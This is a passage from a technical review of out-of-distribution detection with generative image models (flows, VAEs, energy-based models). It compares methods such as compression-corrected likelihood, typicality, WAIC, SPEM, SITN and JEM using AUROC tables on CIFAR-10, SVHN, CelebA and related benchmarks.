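| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
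| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The ID set is again the CIFAR-10 training images, so the last row, which tests unseen CIFAR-10 photographs, should be close to 0.5. Corrected Glow scores 0.618 there, which means it treats these photographs as slightly OOD and makes its 0.736 on CIFAR-100 less impressive. With PixelCNN++, the correction hardly helps on CIFAR-100 and makes TinyImageNet harder to detect.

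The perfect result on constant images follows almost entirely from the formula. A constant image has one of 16.8 million possible colours, which takes only 24 bits to specify, so its L(x) is close to zero. BPD cannot be negative when a model assigns probabilities to images with whole-number pixel values, so the score of a constant image is at most slightly above zero. A photograph scores well above zero if the model compresses it clearly better than FLIF does. Any model that does this for nearly all CIFAR-10 photographs will get an AUROC close to 1.0 on constant images, whatever probability it gives to flat colours. All three models in the 2019 table failed on constant images, and the correction fixes this through the compressor.

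Corrected Glow's AUROC on SVHN depends on the compressor, with 0.787 for PNG, 0.950 for FLIF and 0.974 for JPEG2000. The order changes for a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, where AUROC is 0.841 with PNG, 0.997 with FLIF and 0.493 with JPEG2000. The score therefore requires a choice of compressor, although Serrà and colleagues call it parameter-free. They suggest using whichever compressor produces the smallest file, a criterion that needs no OOD images.

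Two of their appendix tables are captioned as PNG results but list 0.950 for SVHN, which is the FLIF result. Later papers report PNG scores of 0.782 and 0.794, which agree with 0.787. One of the two tables compares Glow models of different sizes, and its SVHN score rises from 0.783 for the middle size to 0.950 for the largest. The largest model's entries match the FLIF results on every dataset, while the middle model's entries are close to the largest model's PNG results. Much of the apparent benefit of a larger model therefore probably comes from the change from PNG to FLIF.

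### When the correction backfires

The compression score subtracts an image's size in bits under the model from its size as a compressed file, which raises the scores of busy images because their files are large. This improves detection when the OOD images are simpler than the training images, but can worsen it when they are more complex. Suppose a face takes 3 bits per value under a model trained on faces and 5 bits as a PNG file, while a busy street photograph takes 4 and 7. Likelihood ranks them correctly, because the face needs fewer bits under the model. The corrected scores are 5 − 3 = 2 for the face and 7 − 4 = 3 for the street, so the street now looks more in-distribution.

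Bomatter, Geary and Gouk report such a reversal in *The Signal in the Noise*. They used PNG to correct the likelihood scores of a continuous normalizing flow, which gradually turns images into noise by following a differential equation.

| Training data | OOD dataset | Likelihood | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 |
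| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 |

The correction raises the AUROC for both OOD datasets when the model is trained on CIFAR-10 and lowers it in the other four cases. Greater complexity in the OOD images cannot explain every decrease, since the last row concerns house numbers, which compress well. The AUROC of 0.077 in that row means that the flow usually saved more bits relative to PNG on house numbers than on the faces it was trained on. PNG is a weak compressor, so the number of bits saved depends partly on how poorly PNG compresses each kind of image.

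Kim and Yoon also used PNG and got a very different result for a model trained on CelebA. The correction raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.016 to 0.800 and made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. The type of flow and the way the face images were prepared may both have contributed to the disagreement. But when Kim and Yoon trained on MNIST and tested on Fashion-MNIST, whose images are more complex, the correction lowered the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.341.

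Lu and colleagues tested whether a correction of this kind removes the preference for simple images within CIFAR-10. They combined Glow's likelihood with JPEG file size and ranked the test images by the combined score. This ranking still correlated at 0.96 with JPEG simplicity and at 0.98 with the ranking by PixelCNN++. They conclude that the correction can change which images a detector rejects without removing the underlying bias.

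The correlation of 0.96 may have a simpler explanation. Lu and colleagues define "JPEG complexity" as the negative of file size, so larger values mean simpler images. The original correction adds file size to the log-likelihood. If they added their own quantity instead, as their label "Glow+JPEG complexity" suggests, they raised the scores of simple images even further. A correlation near 1 would then be expected and would provide no evidence about the correction. JPEG is also a lossy format, meaning it discards detail. Serrà and colleagues require lossless compression because file size corresponds to a probability for the exact image only when no detail is lost.

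If the sign was right, the 0.96 would mean that the correction can separate whole datasets while barely changing the order of images within CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 images that the detector wrongly rejects would then still be mostly busy photographs, even if the AUROC on SVHN was high.

### Typicality and density of states

The typicality test rejects unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed it in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). For a batch of M images, the score is

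s(x₁, …, x_M) = −| (1/M) Σ log p(xᵢ) − m |

where m is the average log-likelihood of the training images. The test assumes that all M images come from the same source.

Averaging log-likelihoods over a batch makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose the ID log-likelihoods follow a Gaussian and the OOD ones follow the same Gaussian shifted by one standard deviation. With single images, the two-sided score has an AUROC of 0.64. The average of M independent log-likelihoods has a standard deviation √M times smaller, so the AUROC rises to 0.73 with pairs and above 0.999 with batches of 25. The model is the same in each case, and the extra information comes from knowing that the images belong together. A monitoring system that receives one OOD image among many ID images does not have this information.

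In a comparison table, Serrà and colleagues list a score of 0.420 on SVHN for the typicality test with batches of two. Later results are far higher even for single images, so this score may be the share of batches that the test rejected at a fixed threshold rather than an AUROC.

Serrà and colleagues also tried the two-sided score on single images. With Glow, the AUROC was 0.963 on constant images and 0.845 on SVHN, but on CelebA it was 0.458, compared with 0.621 for plain likelihood. Bomatter and colleagues found the same pattern, with 0.790 on SVHN and 0.421 on CelebA.

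The CelebA result is below chance because the faces' likelihoods overlap with those of CIFAR-10 and are less spread out. If both sets of likelihoods were Gaussian with the same mean, and the OOD set had half the standard deviation, the OOD image would be closer to the mean than the ID image in about 70% of pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.30. CIFAR-10 likelihoods vary especially widely. In the SVHN test, the most likely and least likely images both came from CIFAR-10, and the images that the typicality score ranked as most OOD were mainly simple CIFAR-10 photographs.

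Another version of the test scores an image by how far the length of its latent vector in a flow is from 55.4, the typical length of a vector drawn from a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian. Kim and Yoon got an AUROC of 0.934 on SVHN with this score, but only 0.006 on Fashion-MNIST with a model trained on MNIST.

Morningstar and colleagues' density of states estimation (DoSE) extends the two-sided test to several statistics. It records the values of each statistic on the training images, fits a smooth curve to their distribution, and adds the log-densities:

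s(x) = Σₖ log qₖ(Tₖ(x))

Tₖ is the k-th statistic and qₖ is its fitted density. For flows, the statistics are the log-likelihood, the log-density of the latent vector and the volume term. The method uses all three because an OOD image may have an ordinary log-likelihood but an unusual latent density or volume term. The three are closely related, since the first is the sum of the other two. Because the formula adds separate densities, it can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values.

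In Bomatter and colleagues' rerun, DoSE scored 0.802 on SVHN and 0.432 on CelebA, slightly better than the typicality score on both. It still ranked many simple CIFAR-10 photographs among the most OOD images. This independently supports Lu and colleagues' broader point that a correction can improve the AUROC without removing a bias related to complexity.

### Disagreement between models

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, trained five Glow models from different random starting points and used a score based on the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion:

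WAIC(x) = mean of log pᵢ(x) − variance of log pᵢ(x)

The mean and variance are taken over the five models. The variance is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty due to limited training data. Because all five models were trained on CIFAR-10, they should assign similar likelihoods to images like those in CIFAR-10, but their training doesn't force them to do so for house numbers.

Choi and colleagues raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.075 with a single model to 1.000 with WAIC, and on CelebA from 0.756 to 0.997. They also tested downsized ImageNet photographs, noise and flipped CIFAR-10 images, but not constant images. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 images flipped upside down stayed near chance, at 0.504.

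*WAIC, but Why?* describes WAIC's success at detecting SVHN images as surprising. For an ensemble fitted to samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian, WAIC, like the likelihood, was highest at the centre, where the density is highest but samples almost never fall. WAIC should therefore have accepted images from a similar region. The paper suggests that it worked because SVHN images are so different from CIFAR-10 that their likelihoods depend heavily on the details of each training run.

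Bomatter and colleagues repeated the method with five continuous flows and got AUROCs of only 0.332 on SVHN and 0.450 on CelebA. Likelihoods varied across the five models about as much for CIFAR-10 images as for SVHN images, so the variance could not separate the two datasets. The researchers suspect that their training method gives more stable likelihoods than Glow does. Their result shows that the original finding does not carry over to every accurate flow, although this was not an exact replication.

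WAIC is sensitive to small disagreements between models and to the choice of units. The likelihood gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 that Nalisnick and colleagues measured was about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats. Because the correction is a variance, a standard deviation of only 48 nats (0.022 BPD) between models on SVHN is enough to cancel that gap if the models agree perfectly about CIFAR-10. Converting log-likelihoods from nats per image to bits per dimension divides the mean by 2,129 but the variance by 2,129². This makes the correction 2,129 times weaker relative to the mean, so WAIC can rank the same images differently.

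### Likelihood regret

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, proposed a score for VAEs that does not require an ensemble. The detector adjusts the trained model to fit the single test image better, then measures how much the log-likelihood has improved:

s(x) = −[log p_adjusted(x) − log p(x)]

The model has already learned to represent images like those in its training data, so further optimisation should raise their likelihood only slightly. It should raise the likelihood of an unfamiliar image much more. The method uses no OOD images, but it has to run an optimisation for every input.

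Constant images could be difficult for likelihood regret. When a model assigns probabilities to images with whole-number pixel values, log-likelihood cannot exceed zero. The grey square takes 1,809 bits under Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow, so its log-likelihood can rise by at most that much, while that of an average CIFAR-10 photograph could in principle rise by about 10,600 bits. Whether the grey square has the greater regret depends on how quickly the adjustment raises each image's log-likelihood, and so on the number of optimisation steps. Neither of the 2026 papers that retested the older scores included likelihood regret, so there is no comparison with the others on the same model.

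### Training on outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used OOD images openly. In general form, training minimises

loss on ID images + λ · penalty on outlier images

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. For a generative model, the penalty discourages high likelihoods on the outliers. The hope is that the model will also give low likelihoods to kinds of images that were not in the outlier set.

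Serrà and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.758 on SVHN and 0.685 on CIFAR-100 for a generative model trained with outlier images, compared with 0.984 and 0.933 for a classifier. The generative model does far better on SVHN than plain likelihood, but worse than the compression score, which used no outliers in training. Training on some OOD images evidently does not guarantee good detection of others. Similarly, training Kirichenko and colleagues' flow against SVHN did not help it separate CelebA.

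### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon's own 2026 method starts from an identity for the gap between the average log-likelihoods of ID data from P and OOD data from Q under a model p:

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H is entropy. Likelihood works on average when the left side is positive. If the OOD data have much lower entropy than the ID data, the entropy terms can make the left side negative even when the model fits P well. Constant images are an extreme case, since their entropy is only 24 bits when every colour is equally likely.

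Noise raises entropy. Kim and Yoon first added Gaussian noise to SVHN images only, and Glow's AUROC rose close to 1 at a standard deviation of about 0.01, or 2.6 levels on the 0–255 scale. A real detector does not know which images to add noise to, so they let a second network decide. Their method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), uses the score

s(x) = log p(x + ε), with ε ~ N(0, ((1 − λ)α)² I)

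where λ is the similarity between x and the most similar training image, and α sets the overall amount of noise. A ResNet-152 classifier trained on ImageNet supplies the features for comparing images. With α = 0.4, an image with a similarity of 0.5 gets noise with a standard deviation of 51 levels.

Kim and Yoon tested ten dataset pairs drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, CelebA, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with no constant images. SPEM scored 0.992 on SVHN and 0.983 on CelebA. But the similarity λ alone, without any generative model, scored 0.995 and 0.989. When they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise, the scores were 0.994 and 0.988. The flow was then mostly measuring the amount of noise, which λ determines. Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM beats λ alone.

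To test whether the flow adds anything when similarity is less informative, they replaced λ with random numbers that separated ID from OOD images with an AUROC of about 0.76. For models trained on SVHN, SPEM then scored between 0.78 and 0.82, which is better than the random numbers alone but well below plain likelihood, which scored at least 0.995 on the same three pairs.

### Testing the latent vector

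Bomatter and colleagues leave the image unchanged and examine the latent vector z that the flow produces from it. If the flow is accurate and the image is in-distribution, the 3,072 entries of z should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian, so a single image provides thousands of values for a statistical test. Their method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), uses two statistics.

The first is the Anderson–Darling statistic, which compares the sorted entries z₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ z₍D₎ with the Gaussian distribution function Φ:

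A = −D − Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/D) · [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))]

A large value of A means that the distribution of the entries has the wrong average, spread or shape. The second statistic, C, is the standard deviation of the vector's power spectrum divided by the spectrum's mean. It is close to 1 for independent Gaussian noise and larger when a repeating pattern concentrates power at a few frequencies. SITN converts A and C into their percentiles among held-out CIFAR-10 images and uses the larger percentile as its OOD score.

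SITN can detect vectors that a test of distance alone would accept, such as one whose entries all equal 1. Its AUROC was 0.946 on SVHN and 0.671 on CelebA, compared with 0.802 and 0.432 for DoSE on the same flow. For the model trained on CelebA, its AUROC was 0.910 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on SVHN, the two cases in which the compression score failed badly.

Bomatter and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and reduced contrast. SITN averaged 0.85, DoSE 0.78, the typicality score 0.69 and plain likelihood 0.59. On reduced contrast, however, DoSE scored 0.70 and SITN only 0.60.

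Bomatter and colleagues did not test constant images. SITN would probably flag many of them, because large flat areas remain visible in the latent vector and increase A. Flat backgrounds in CIFAR-10 photographs have the same effect, and SITN wrongly flags those photographs. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that a limitation of the network architecture causes this. A high AUROC on constant images would therefore partly reflect the flow's difficulty with flat areas in general.

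### A batch test with probabilistic circuits

In *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) returned to judging several inputs together. A probabilistic circuit is a generative model that builds a joint distribution from sums and products of simpler distributions. Each internal node gives the probability of some subset of the variables, and certain circuits allow exact calculation of averages under the model.

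The method collects the probabilities from selected nodes into a vector for each input and averages the vectors over a test batch. The distance

d = ‖μ_P − μ̂_Q‖

compares this average, μ̂_Q, with the average μ_P that the circuit predicts for ID data. Even for an ID batch of T inputs, the distance is not zero, because the sample varies. Its expected square is tr(Σ_P)/T, where tr(Σ_P) is the total variance of the vector's entries under the model. Larger batches therefore reveal smaller differences. Since the circuit supplies both μ_P and Σ_P, the test can set its threshold without held-out ID data.

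Bhumika K and colleagues report better detection on tabular data and MNIST than with likelihood, typicality and several other baselines. The method handles only discrete variables. Their tests do not include the usual colour-image benchmark, and a batch result would not be comparable with AUROCs for single images. The test also cannot distinguish two different distributions that give the same average vector, however large the batch.

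### Hidden information about the OOD images

Only outlier exposure trains on OOD images, but other methods can use information about them in less obvious ways. The next table gives AUROCs on SVHN and constant images for models trained on CIFAR-10, along with the main information each method uses beyond the training images. A dash means there is no result to compare.

| Score | SVHN, 2018–2020 | SVHN, 2026 | Constant images | Additional information |
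|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.912 | 0.851 | – | Two settings for the background model |
| Compressed size | 0.950 | 0.782 and 0.794 | 1.000 | Choice of compressor; correction aimed at simple images |
| Typicality, single images | 0.845 | 0.790 and 0.887 | 0.963 | Knowledge that OOD likelihoods can be too high |
| WAIC | 1.000 | 0.332 | – | None in the score itself |
| DoSE | – | 0.802 | – | Choice of statistics |
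| Outlier exposure | 0.758 | – | – | Outlier images in training |
| SPEM | – | 0.992 | – | Classifier trained on ImageNet; amount of noise |
| SITN | – | 0.946 | – | Choice of statistics |

Tuning is the easiest kind of hidden information to identify. Kim and Yoon used α = 0.4 for all ten pairs, but they examined the effect of α on those same pairs. The AUROC changed little between 0.3 and 0.5, so tuning probably didn't inflate their results much. They suggest choosing α with a separate OOD dataset, which would again introduce an assumption about what unfamiliar images look like. Their classifier is a larger source of outside information because it was trained on a huge collection of labelled photographs. This training helps it distinguish house numbers and faces from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles before the flow scores any images.

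The correction by Serrà and colleagues has nothing to tune, but they designed it after finding that simple images got the highest likelihoods. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the largest gains came on the five of their eleven OOD datasets that are simpler than CIFAR-10 and had received higher likelihoods. Designing a correction around a known fault is reasonable, but the gains on those five datasets are weak evidence that it will work on other kinds of images.

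Reversing the datasets tests whether a correction aimed at simple OOD images also works on complex ones. With SVHN as the training data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, plain likelihood scored 0.980 in Bomatter and colleagues' tests. The compression score (0.729), WAIC (0.745) and typicality (0.954) did worse, while DoSE (0.984) and SITN (0.986) did slightly better. In a benchmark that only trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the compression score would have looked like a large improvement over plain likelihood.

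## Trials of energy-based and diffusion models

Other researchers kept the simple score and changed the model. Most studied EBMs, because these had outperformed PixelCNN++ and Glow in the 2019 table, and nearly all used the negative energy, −E(x), as the detection score.

### How an EBM learns

An EBM's log-likelihood is −E(x) − log Z. Changing the network's weights θ changes both terms, and the gradient for a training image x is

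∇_θ log p(x) = −∇_θ E(x) + average of ∇_θ E(x′) over samples x′ from the model

The second term comes from log Z. Following this gradient lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of images the model produces, called negative samples. Training settles when the samples resemble the data, because the two effects then balance.

To get negative samples, Du and Mordatch take noisy steps towards lower energy, a procedure called Langevin dynamics:

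xₖ = xₖ₋₁ − (λ/2) ∇ₓE(xₖ₋₁) + ω, with ω ~ N(0, λ)

With infinitely many, infinitely small steps, the samples follow the model's distribution exactly. In practice, researchers take finitely many steps and tune the step size and the noise separately. If the step multiplies the gradient by η and the noise has variance s², the procedure approximately samples from a density proportional to exp(−(2η/s²)E(x)) instead of exp(−E(x)). With little noise, the samples therefore concentrate in the regions of lowest energy.

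Du and Mordatch offered two explanations for the EBM's lead, negative sampling and freedom from the structural constraints of PixelCNN++ and Glow, but did not test them separately. They reported that the AUROC improved during training, which suggests that training contributes something beyond the architecture. Yoon, Noh and colleagues wrote in *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection* (2023) that nobody had yet formally analysed the reason for the lead, though they considered negative sampling a probable factor.

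The negative-sampling explanation has a theoretical difficulty. The gradient above is the gradient of the log-likelihood, which Glow and PixelCNN++ also maximise. Their densities sum to one by construction, so raising the density of photographs automatically lowers it elsewhere. With perfect sampling, negative samples would only give an EBM this same effect. A perfect sampler would also almost never produce a flat colour, if flat colours have as little total probability as they appear to have under Glow.

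Any advantage from negative sampling may therefore depend on the sampler being imperfect. A sampler that moves from noise towards the lowest energies could reach regions with high density but almost no total probability, and training would then raise their energy. This explanation is consistent with the 2019 results but unproven.

### JEM: adding labels

JEM, the model of Grathwohl and colleagues, starts from an ordinary classifier, which gives each class y a number f(x)[y]. JEM turns these numbers into an energy:

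E(x) = −log Σ_y exp(f(x)[y])

Training maximises log p(x) + log p(y | x), so the network learns to classify and model images at the same time. Unlike the 2019 EBM, the network needs class labels. The table lists AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10. "Confidence" is the largest class probability, and the Wide-ResNet is a standard classifier.

| Model and score | SVHN | Interpolation | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
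|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 EBM, likelihood | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| JEM, likelihood | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, confidence | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| JEM, gradient score | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Wide-ResNet, confidence | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

JEM's likelihood shows its largest gain over the 2019 EBM on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set, where the EBM was at chance. Grathwohl and colleagues suggest that labels are responsible for the gain. But labels alone are not enough, since a class-conditional Glow did no better on CIFAR-100 than an unconditional one (0.51 against 0.55). On every dataset except CelebA, JEM's likelihood is a worse detector than the confidence of a classifier that was not trained to model images.

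The gradient score responds to the typical set argument. If a point has high density but its surroundings hold little probability, the density should fall steeply around it. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore use

s(x) = −‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖

This score beats JEM's likelihood on all four datasets. For Glow, its AUROC is 0.95 on SVHN but only 0.27 on interpolated images and 0.29 on CelebA. Another weakness is that it would rank the exact top of a smooth peak as perfectly in-distribution, however narrow the peak, because the gradient there is zero.

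*Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022) also finds JEM and a successor, JEM++, worse than a standard classifier, and links this to data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of images). Three models trained on unaltered images, including the 2021 model of Du and colleagues, detect OOD images better. The 2021 model uses augmentation only on the images from which sampling starts. The three models differ from JEM in several other ways, so the link is only a correlation.

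### Better negative samples

Later EBMs mostly changed how training obtains its negative samples. Du and colleagues noticed that the usual method ignores the part of the gradient that reflects how changing the energy function changes the sampler's output. A model trained without this part can learn an energy landscape that the sampler cannot explore. They added a term that favors samples that have low energy and differ from one another. They also summed energies computed at full, half and quarter resolution.

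There is some direct evidence that these changes removed false low-energy regions. After 1,000 steps towards lower energy, the 2019 EBM produced strangely coloured images, while the new model's images still looked natural. But Du and colleagues removed the changes one at a time only when measuring image quality, so it is unclear which improved detection.

Diffusion recovery likelihood (DRL), which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes sampling easier. It adds Gaussian noise to a training image x to get x̃ and trains the model to recover the original:

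p(x | x̃) ∝ exp(−E(x) − ‖x − x̃‖² / 2σ²)

The second term keeps the sampler close to x̃, so a short run is enough. Yoon and colleagues argue that this weakens detection, because the negative samples stay near the training photographs and leave much of the space uncovered.

Manifold projection-diffusion recovery (MPDR) uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs the image from it. MPDR encodes a photograph, adds noise to the code and decodes the result. The decoded image differs from the original in colours or shapes, whereas noise added to pixels mainly makes an image grainy. The sampler starts from the decoded image, and training raises the energy of the images the sampler reaches, called negative samples. Using several autoencoders with codes of different lengths makes the negative samples more varied.

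*Learning Energy-Based Models by Cooperative Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* again uses Gaussian noise. Its model, CDRL, learns energies at six noise levels and trains a second network at each level to propose starting points for the sampler. The detection score is the energy at the lowest noise level.

The paper's comparison also includes VAEBM and CLEL. VAEBM adds an energy function to NVAE, a large variational autoencoder. CLEL trains its energy function together with features from contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels to give similar codes to altered copies of the same photograph and different codes to different photographs.

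The next table gives the AUROCs from that comparison, with the lower scores that Yoon and colleagues reported for the 2021 model in brackets. The last column is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones in a classifier's feature space, so lower is better.

| Model | SVHN | Textures | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 EBM | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 40.6 |
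| NVAE (no energy function) | 0.42 | – | 0.56 | 0.68 | – |
| VAEBM | 0.83 | – | 0.62 | 0.77 | 12.2 |
| Du and colleagues, 2021 | 0.91 (0.78) | 0.88 (0.73) | 0.83 (0.53) | – (0.54) | 25.1 |
| DRL | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 9.6 |
| CLEL | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 15.3 |
| MPDR-S | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.73 | – |
| MPDR-R | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.83 | – |
| CDRL | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 4.3 |

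MPDR-S has an ordinary energy network, while MPDR-R uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error as the energy. The DRL scores come from Yoon and colleagues, who were presenting a competing method.

By 2023, several of these models had nearly solved SVHN, but CIFAR-100 remained difficult. MPDR-S has the highest score on SVHN, 0.99, but only 0.56 on CIFAR-100. DRL scores 0.88 on SVHN and below chance on both Textures and CIFAR-100. CDRL is the exception, with almost equal scores on SVHN and CIFAR-100. Excluding the disputed 2021 model, the rank correlation between SVHN and CIFAR-100 scores across the seven remaining EBMs is about 0.05. Seven models are too few for a firm estimate, but good results on SVHN have evidently not reliably predicted good results on CIFAR-100.

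Yoon and colleagues' argument about coverage is consistent with some of these results. DRL's negative samples are variations on CIFAR-10 photographs, so little in its training would raise the energy of a woven pattern. MPDR, whose negative samples are more varied, scores higher on Textures. But CDRL, which also relies on Gaussian noise, beats both versions of MPDR on CIFAR-100.

The closest to a before-and-after comparison is between NVAE and VAEBM, which adds an energy function to NVAE. VAEBM's AUROC is double NVAE's on SVHN but only 0.06 higher on CIFAR-100. Image quality does not explain the differences in AUROC either. The two EBMs with the best FIDs, CDRL and DRL, score 0.65 and 0.45 on Textures, while CLEL scores 0.94 with a worse FID. CLEL's features may explain its higher score, but this comparison does not isolate their effect.

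Yoon and colleagues also tested near-OOD detection on handwritten digits by leaving one digit out of training and treating it as the anomaly. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. When the missing digit was 4, the 2019 EBM scored 0.106, a plain autoencoder 0.204 and an EBM defined on short latent codes 0.630. The 2019 EBM also scored lower than the autoencoder when the missing digit was 5 or 7.

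### Elflein and colleagues' comparison

All these models differ in architecture as well as training. Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, held the architecture fixed and varied the training. For images they used a small Wide-ResNet, and for two tabular datasets a simple five-layer network. They trained each in three ways:

- Contrastive divergence (CD) raises the energy of Langevin samples, much as Du and Mordatch did. Training failed with 20 sampling steps, so they used 100.
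- VERA also uses negative samples but gets them from a separate generator network.
- Sliced score matching (SSM) uses no negative samples. It fits the gradient of the log-density at the training images.

The baselines were a normalizing flow (Glow for images) and the energy of an ordinary classifier. The OOD sets included natural images, held-out classes from the tabular datasets, constant inputs and noise.

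The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve in percent, with ID images as the positive class. With equal numbers of ID and OOD images, a random score gets about 50, and a completely reversed ranking gets 100 × (1 − ln 2), or about 30.7, rather than 0. Several models got exactly 30.69 on SVHN images with unscaled pixel values, so those test sets were evidently equal in size and the ranking was completely reversed. The next table shows the results for CIFAR-10, with the reported spread where it is especially large.

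| Model | SVHN | Textures | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | LSUN | Constant | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 31.6 | 50.2 | 58.3 | 74.7 | 63.0 | 30.9 | 83.7 |
| Classifier energy | 47.5 | 39.2 | 62.8 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 45.3 | 61.1 ± 21.0 |
| EBM, CD | 60.7 ± 24.6 | 76.2 ± 17.4 | 50.5 | 43.9 | 54.4 ± 11.4 | 58.8 ± 28.2 | 100.0 |
| EBM, VERA | 37.3 | 46.3 | 56.0 | 74.0 | 67.4 | 31.5 | 100.0 |
| EBM, SSM | 45.8 | 48.8 | 53.8 | 57.7 | 52.8 | 47.2 ± 15.6 | 70.3 ± 31.4 |

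LSUN is a collection of scene photographs. Elflein and colleagues cite a paper on surface-defect inspection as the source of their Textures set, so it may not be the Describable Textures photographs. Their constant images are all grey because every value in an image is the same number.

Across all the datasets, including the tabular ones, EBMs did 11.9% better than the flow when trained with CD, 4.3% better with VERA and 4.3% worse with SSM. Elflein and colleagues conclude that EBMs have no consistent advantage. On the five natural image sets in the table, the differences are small, with averages of 57.1 for CD, 56.2 for VERA, 51.8 for SSM and 55.6 for Glow. CD clearly beats Glow on SVHN and Textures, as in 2019, but loses to it on CIFAR-100, CelebA and LSUN.

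These results bear on both of Du and Mordatch's ideas. All three EBMs are free of Glow's invertibility constraint, but only CD clearly beats Glow on Textures, so removing the constraint is not enough by itself. Negative sampling seems to help with noise, where CD and VERA score perfectly and SSM is erratic, which makes sense because SSM's training never uses images far from the training set. But VERA also uses negative samples and does worse than SSM on SVHN and constant images. On constant images, it ranks almost every grey square above the photographs, as Glow does.

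The spread in scores matters as much as the averages. CD scored 58.8 ± 28.2 on constant images, so some copies of the model probably detected grey squares well while others ranked them almost completely backwards. The result from a single trained EBM, such as the one in the 2019 table, is therefore a poor guide to how another would perform.

Elflein and colleagues found no consistent advantage for EBMs, even though the way they selected models should, if anything, have favoured EBMs. For CIFAR-10, they chose models by their detection scores on validation images from CelebA and CIFAR-100, two of the OOD sets in the test, but they stopped Glow's training according to its likelihood.

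### Labels, features and bottlenecks

Elflein and colleagues suspected that EBMs, like flows, learn local pixel patterns instead of content. To test this, they gave Fashion-MNIST models images made of blocks of averaged noise, a version of Serrà and colleagues' pooling experiment. An EBM trained without labels gave smoother images higher likelihoods, while one trained with labels was unaffected. When they adjusted clothing pictures to make them as likely as possible, the garments became almost unrecognisable under the model without labels but mostly kept their class under the model with labels.

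Averaging noise also reduces contrast, so the first result has the same weakness as the original experiment. Still, it is direct evidence that an EBM can assign higher likelihood to smooth images, as other models do.

They then tried three remedies. The first adds a classification loss, as in JEM. Across all datasets, this improved detection of natural OOD data by 29.6%, mainly because of gains on clothing images and tabular data. On CIFAR-10, detection of natural images got 10.8% worse with CD and 1.2% worse with VERA, but improved by 7.3% with SSM. Detection of constant inputs and noise fell on average, and CD's score on constant images dropped from 58.8 to 31.3, an almost complete reversal. Elflein and colleagues found that a strong classification loss makes the density grow rapidly far from the training data, so the model treats inputs as more familiar the farther they are from that data.

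The second remedy trains the EBM on features taken from a classifier instead of on pixels. The gains on CIFAR-10 were much larger.

| EBM | SVHN | Textures | CIFAR-100 | Constant | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD, pixels | 60.7 | 76.2 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 100.0 |
| CD, classifier features | 97.4 | 98.6 | 77.9 | 99.9 | 87.5 |
| VERA, pixels | 37.3 | 46.3 | 56.0 | 31.5 | 100.0 |
| VERA, classifier features | 83.6 | 78.5 | 76.7 | 84.0 | 36.2 |
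| SSM, pixels | 45.8 | 48.8 | 53.8 | 47.2 | 70.3 |
| SSM, classifier features | 74.7 | 69.8 | 84.7 | 65.6 | 64.5 |

Changing the input to classifier features matters more here than the choice of training method, and it helps on CIFAR-100 as well as on SVHN. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' result for flows. But the features also introduce new failures. VERA's score on noise falls almost to the minimum, and on SVHN images with unscaled pixel values, both CD and VERA rank every OOD image above the photographs. A classifier's features describe content well for images somewhat like its training data but can be arbitrary for other images.

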